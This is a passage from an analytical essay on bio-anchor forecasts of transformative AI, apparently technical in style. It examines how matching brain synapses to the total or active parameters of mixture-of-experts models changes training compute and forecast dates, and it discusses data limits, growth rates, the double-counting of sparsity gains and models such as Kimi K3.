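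Repeating data can cover part of the shortfall. Nesov cites experiments from 2023 in which training on the same data up to about five times was nearly as good as having five times as much new data, and repeating it up to 15 times was still somewhat useful. Fifteen passes through 40 trillion tokens would give 600 trillion, a little less than the total match needs. With 100 trillion tokens of usable text, seven passes would be enough.

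One commenter questioned whether these results apply to such large datasets. The experiments used less than a trillion tokens, whereas a dataset of 40 trillion may already contain many differently worded explanations of the same facts, so repeating it could help less than repeating a small one. Nesov replied that adding poor text can do more harm than repeating good text. In the 2023 experiments, training twice on the better half of a dataset worked better than training once on all of it. He also noted that at compute-optimal ratios the loss kept falling for up to about 60 repetitions, though only one dataset was tested.

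Even 60 passes through 100 trillion tokens would give only 6e15 tokens. That would be enough for the dense model and the dense-equivalent match if the later passes still taught the model much, but it is less than a third of what the active match needs. Training a model that large at these ratios would require other kinds of data, such as video or AI-written text, and the scaling laws for web text don't show how many tokens of those would be needed.

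## How far does the choice move training compute and the forecast date?

For a model as sparse as Kimi K2, switching from the total match to the active match multiplies training compute by about 1,000. At the growth rates that forecasters use, this delays the forecast date by three to five years. Cotra's error about the growth rate moved her forecast by more than that.

### Training compute for each match

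Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. The table shows this figure multiplied by each model's active parameters and token count, for a brain with 1e14 synapses.

| Model | Training compute | Relative to the total match |
|---|---|---|
| Total match | 1.3e28 FLOP | 1 |
| Per-step match | 6.5e28 FLOP | 5 |
| Dense-equivalent match | 4.1e29 FLOP | 32 |
| Dense, 1e14 parameters | 2.4e30 FLOP | 190 |
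| Active match | 1.3e31 FLOP | 1,000 |
| Compute match | 1.5e32 FLOP | 11,000 |

According to Franzen, Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. If each GPU can do 2.5e15 FLOP per second and training used 40% of that, the run took about 2e25 FLOP. The total match would take 600 times as much compute, and the active match 600,000 times as much.

Each token counts as one training example in these figures. Cotra's short horizon has a median of 32 subjective seconds, which is 128 tokens at a reading speed of four tokens per second. Using that horizon would multiply every row by 128 but leave the ratios between the rows unchanged.

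The factor of 1,000 comes from the way compute grows with model size. Let S be the number of synapses, and suppose that data is proportional to active parameters, so that D = c × N_act. Then

training FLOP = 6 × N_act × D = 6 × c × N_act²

The total match has a × S active parameters and the active match has S, so

compute for active match / compute for total match = S² / (a × S)² = 1/a²

The ratio is the same if data is proportional to total parameters, because both counts grow by 1/a when the active fraction stays fixed. The value of 1/a² is about 1,000 for K2, 330 for DeepSeek-V3 and 13 for Mixtral.

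If data grows as a power α of model size, the ratio becomes 1/a^(1+α). Cotra's exponent of 0.8 gives about 500. Zoubeirou a Mayaki concludes that developers should increase data and active capacity together, as many already do. The exponent of 1.04 derived for web text gives about 1,200. The four fitted data laws disagree widely about token counts and give ratios from about 140 to 600.

They differ far more in the absolute amount. With Abnar and colleagues' law, the total match would take about 4e25 FLOP, as much as Meta used for Llama 3 405B and about 1/300 of the figure in the table. The choice of data law can therefore matter almost as much as the choice of match.

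### Converting the factor into years

If the compute available for training grows g-fold each year, a factor of R takes ln R / ln g years. The usual measure is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander reports that Cotra's inputs implied growth of 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold, with 3.6 times as much physical compute each year and 3.0 times the efficiency. (The figure of 3.6 appears twice by coincidence: once for Cotra's total and once for physical compute alone.)

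| Change | Factor | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total match to dense-equivalent match | 32 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Total match to active match | 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 1e14 to 1e15 synapses | 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Lowest to highest data law, for the total match | 300 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Short to medium horizon | 1,000 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Short to long horizon | 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 5.8 |

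Each of Cotra's median horizons is about 1,000 times as long as the one before. Moving from the total match to the active match therefore delays the forecast date by as many years as lengthening the horizon from 32 seconds to 8.8 hours.

Alexander thinks the horizon hardly affects the forecast, for two reasons. First, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. Second, the forecast has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, which makes the differences between horizons look small. The second reason is weaker, since Cotra's horizons span six of those twelve. The first doesn't apply to the choice of match, because a different match shifts all three of Cotra's horizons in the same direction, so averaging over them doesn't cancel the shift.

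Alexander also cites evidence about horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its measurements in early 2026 showed models completing tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. He thinks this rules out the anchor based on seconds. He also doubts that horizons of years are necessary, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks.

The error in the growth rate affected the forecast date more than the choice of match did. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold a year. That ten-year difference is two to three times the effect of switching between the total and active matches. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

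The choice moves the forecast date less when software and physical compute improve faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold software progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. If physical compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, the factor of 1,000 would take less than two years to cover at the best guess, and 1.3 to 3.5 years across the interval.

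Such growth may not last. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of language model, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. If this is right, software progress will slow when developers stop expanding their training runs. At a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, the factor of 1,000 would take 17 years. However, the evidence comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the result depends on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

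### Waiting for an expensive model

The exchange over Hoffmann's data law showed that a technique that makes training more efficient can push an anchor's forecast date later, because the anchor sets the parameter count from the brain's compute. As nostalgebraist put it, the forecast is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'", even if the model keeps getting better in the meantime.

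Suppose a forecaster starts with a dense model of 1e14 parameters, which takes 2.4e30 FLOP to train, and then assumes that developers will use an MoE design with K2's active fraction. The effect depends on whether the forecaster holds total or active parameters at 1e14.

| Quantity held at 1e14 | Change in training compute | Shift in date at 3.6-fold growth | Dense-equivalent size of the new model |
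|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 190 times less | 4.1 years earlier | 1.8e13 |
| Dense-equivalent size | 6 times less | 1.4 years earlier | 1e14 |
| Active parameters | 5.5 times more | 1.3 years later | 5.7e14 |

With active parameters held fixed, the new model performs like a dense one almost six times as large, by the square-root rule. The forecast date is more than a year later because it is now the date for this better model, even though developers could match the original one sooner.

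Holding total parameters fixed has the opposite problem. It makes the forecast date four years earlier, but most of the compute saving comes from accepting a weaker model. The saving equals the efficiency gain from sparsity, about sixfold on Nesov's estimate, only when dense-equivalent size is held fixed.

Under Cotra's own formula, if F stays fixed and P counts total parameters, the 16-fold to 32-fold increase in data also delays the forecast by 2.2 to 2.7 years at 3.6-fold annual growth.

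In the comments under nostalgebraist's post, Kokotajlo responded by lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. Hilton, who had thought the new data law would delay the anchor by a few years, replied that this depends on how much progress the forecaster already expected. A forecast that already includes steady algorithmic progress should move earlier only if a discovery is better than that trend. Hilton didn't think this discovery came close to several years of unexpected progress.

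### Counting sparsity twice

The trend in algorithmic progress also includes gains from MoE. Cotra estimated how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods, then reduced that amount each year for algorithmic progress. Researchers measure this progress by comparing newer models with older ones, and many of the newer ones are MoE models. In one of Epoch AI's examples, gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model, does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, a dense model trained with about the same amount of compute. The measured improvement therefore includes any benefit from sparsity.

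A forecaster could therefore count sparsity twice by comparing the total match's 1.3e28 FLOP with effective compute measured in 2020 terms. The requirement is low because the model is sparse, and effective compute is high partly because recent models are sparse. To avoid this, the forecaster can start from a dense model and apply the whole trend, or start from an MoE model and remove the MoE gain from the trend.

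The size of the possible error depends on how much compute MoE designs save. Gundlach and colleagues surveyed earlier work and put the saving at no more than twofold. One study they cite found a slightly smaller saving, and another found a much smaller one. A third reported larger gains but did not compare the models at equal compute.

Nesov's sixfold estimate is higher because he gives each design the amount of data that suits it. Training both the dense and the sparse model at the dense model's ratio of tokens to parameters understates how much compute sparsity can save. Gundlach and colleagues also stopped at 2023 and left out newer methods for choosing the number of experts, whose benefits may grow with scale.

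Kimi's developers say that K3 turns training compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. They credit new attention methods and better training and data, as well as the larger pool of experts. K3 also uses a slightly larger share of its parameters than K2 does, so sparsity probably explains only a small part of the gain.

Counting an efficiency gain of two to six twice would make a forecast too early by about 0.5 to 1.4 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or 0.3 to 0.8 years at 10.7-fold. That gain is much smaller than the factor of 190 between the total match and a dense model. On Nesov's estimate, efficiency accounts for a factor of about six, and the remaining factor of 32 comes from requiring a less capable model. A forecaster could accept that reduction on the separate ground that a model needs only as many stored connections as the brain, but the lower training compute of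 MoE models is not enough to justify it.

Efficiency gains also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. They suggest that a component can perform unusually badly in a system designed for something else. Multiplying a separate MoE factor by the rest of algorithmic progress could therefore overstate the total, even if the trend did not already include MoE models.

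MoE designs may also add little to future growth. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger MoE models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers. If that is right, developers gain once by adopting the design, and a forecaster should not project the gain forward as an annual rate. Tian and colleagues find that the advantage grows with compute, which suggests the gains could continue, though the active fractions of the largest open models have fallen little since mid-2025.

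Much recent progress may have come from better data rather than from sparsity or other changes to model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, compared the methods and datasets of GPT-2's time with newer ones. The newest model design was OLMo-2, which is dense, and the newest dataset was a much larger and better-filtered collection of web text. The improvement from data was larger, although the article calls it naive to conclude that data engineering explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. If data does explain most of it, MoE gains make up a smaller share of the trend, so less progress can be counted twice.

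### The largest models of 2026

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight release up to July 2026. Its total parameter count is 36 times smaller than 1e14, and its active count about 960 times smaller. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports a plan for 6 trillion parameters, 17 times too few for the total match. The *Kimi K3* report does not disclose the number of training tokens, but at K2's ratio of 475 tokens per active parameter, training would have taken about 3e25 FLOP, about 400 times less than the total match. Yet Kimi reports that K3 built a working compiler for GPU programs, and that an early version did most of the team's GPU code optimisation late in K3's development. Models can evidently do skilled engineering with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, on either count, so none of the matches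 sets a minimum for useful ability. This does not show that a transformative model could be this small, because no model has yet had transformative effects. If a model of K3's size did have them, even the total match would have overestimated the parameters needed by a factor of 36, and the active match by a factor of about 960.
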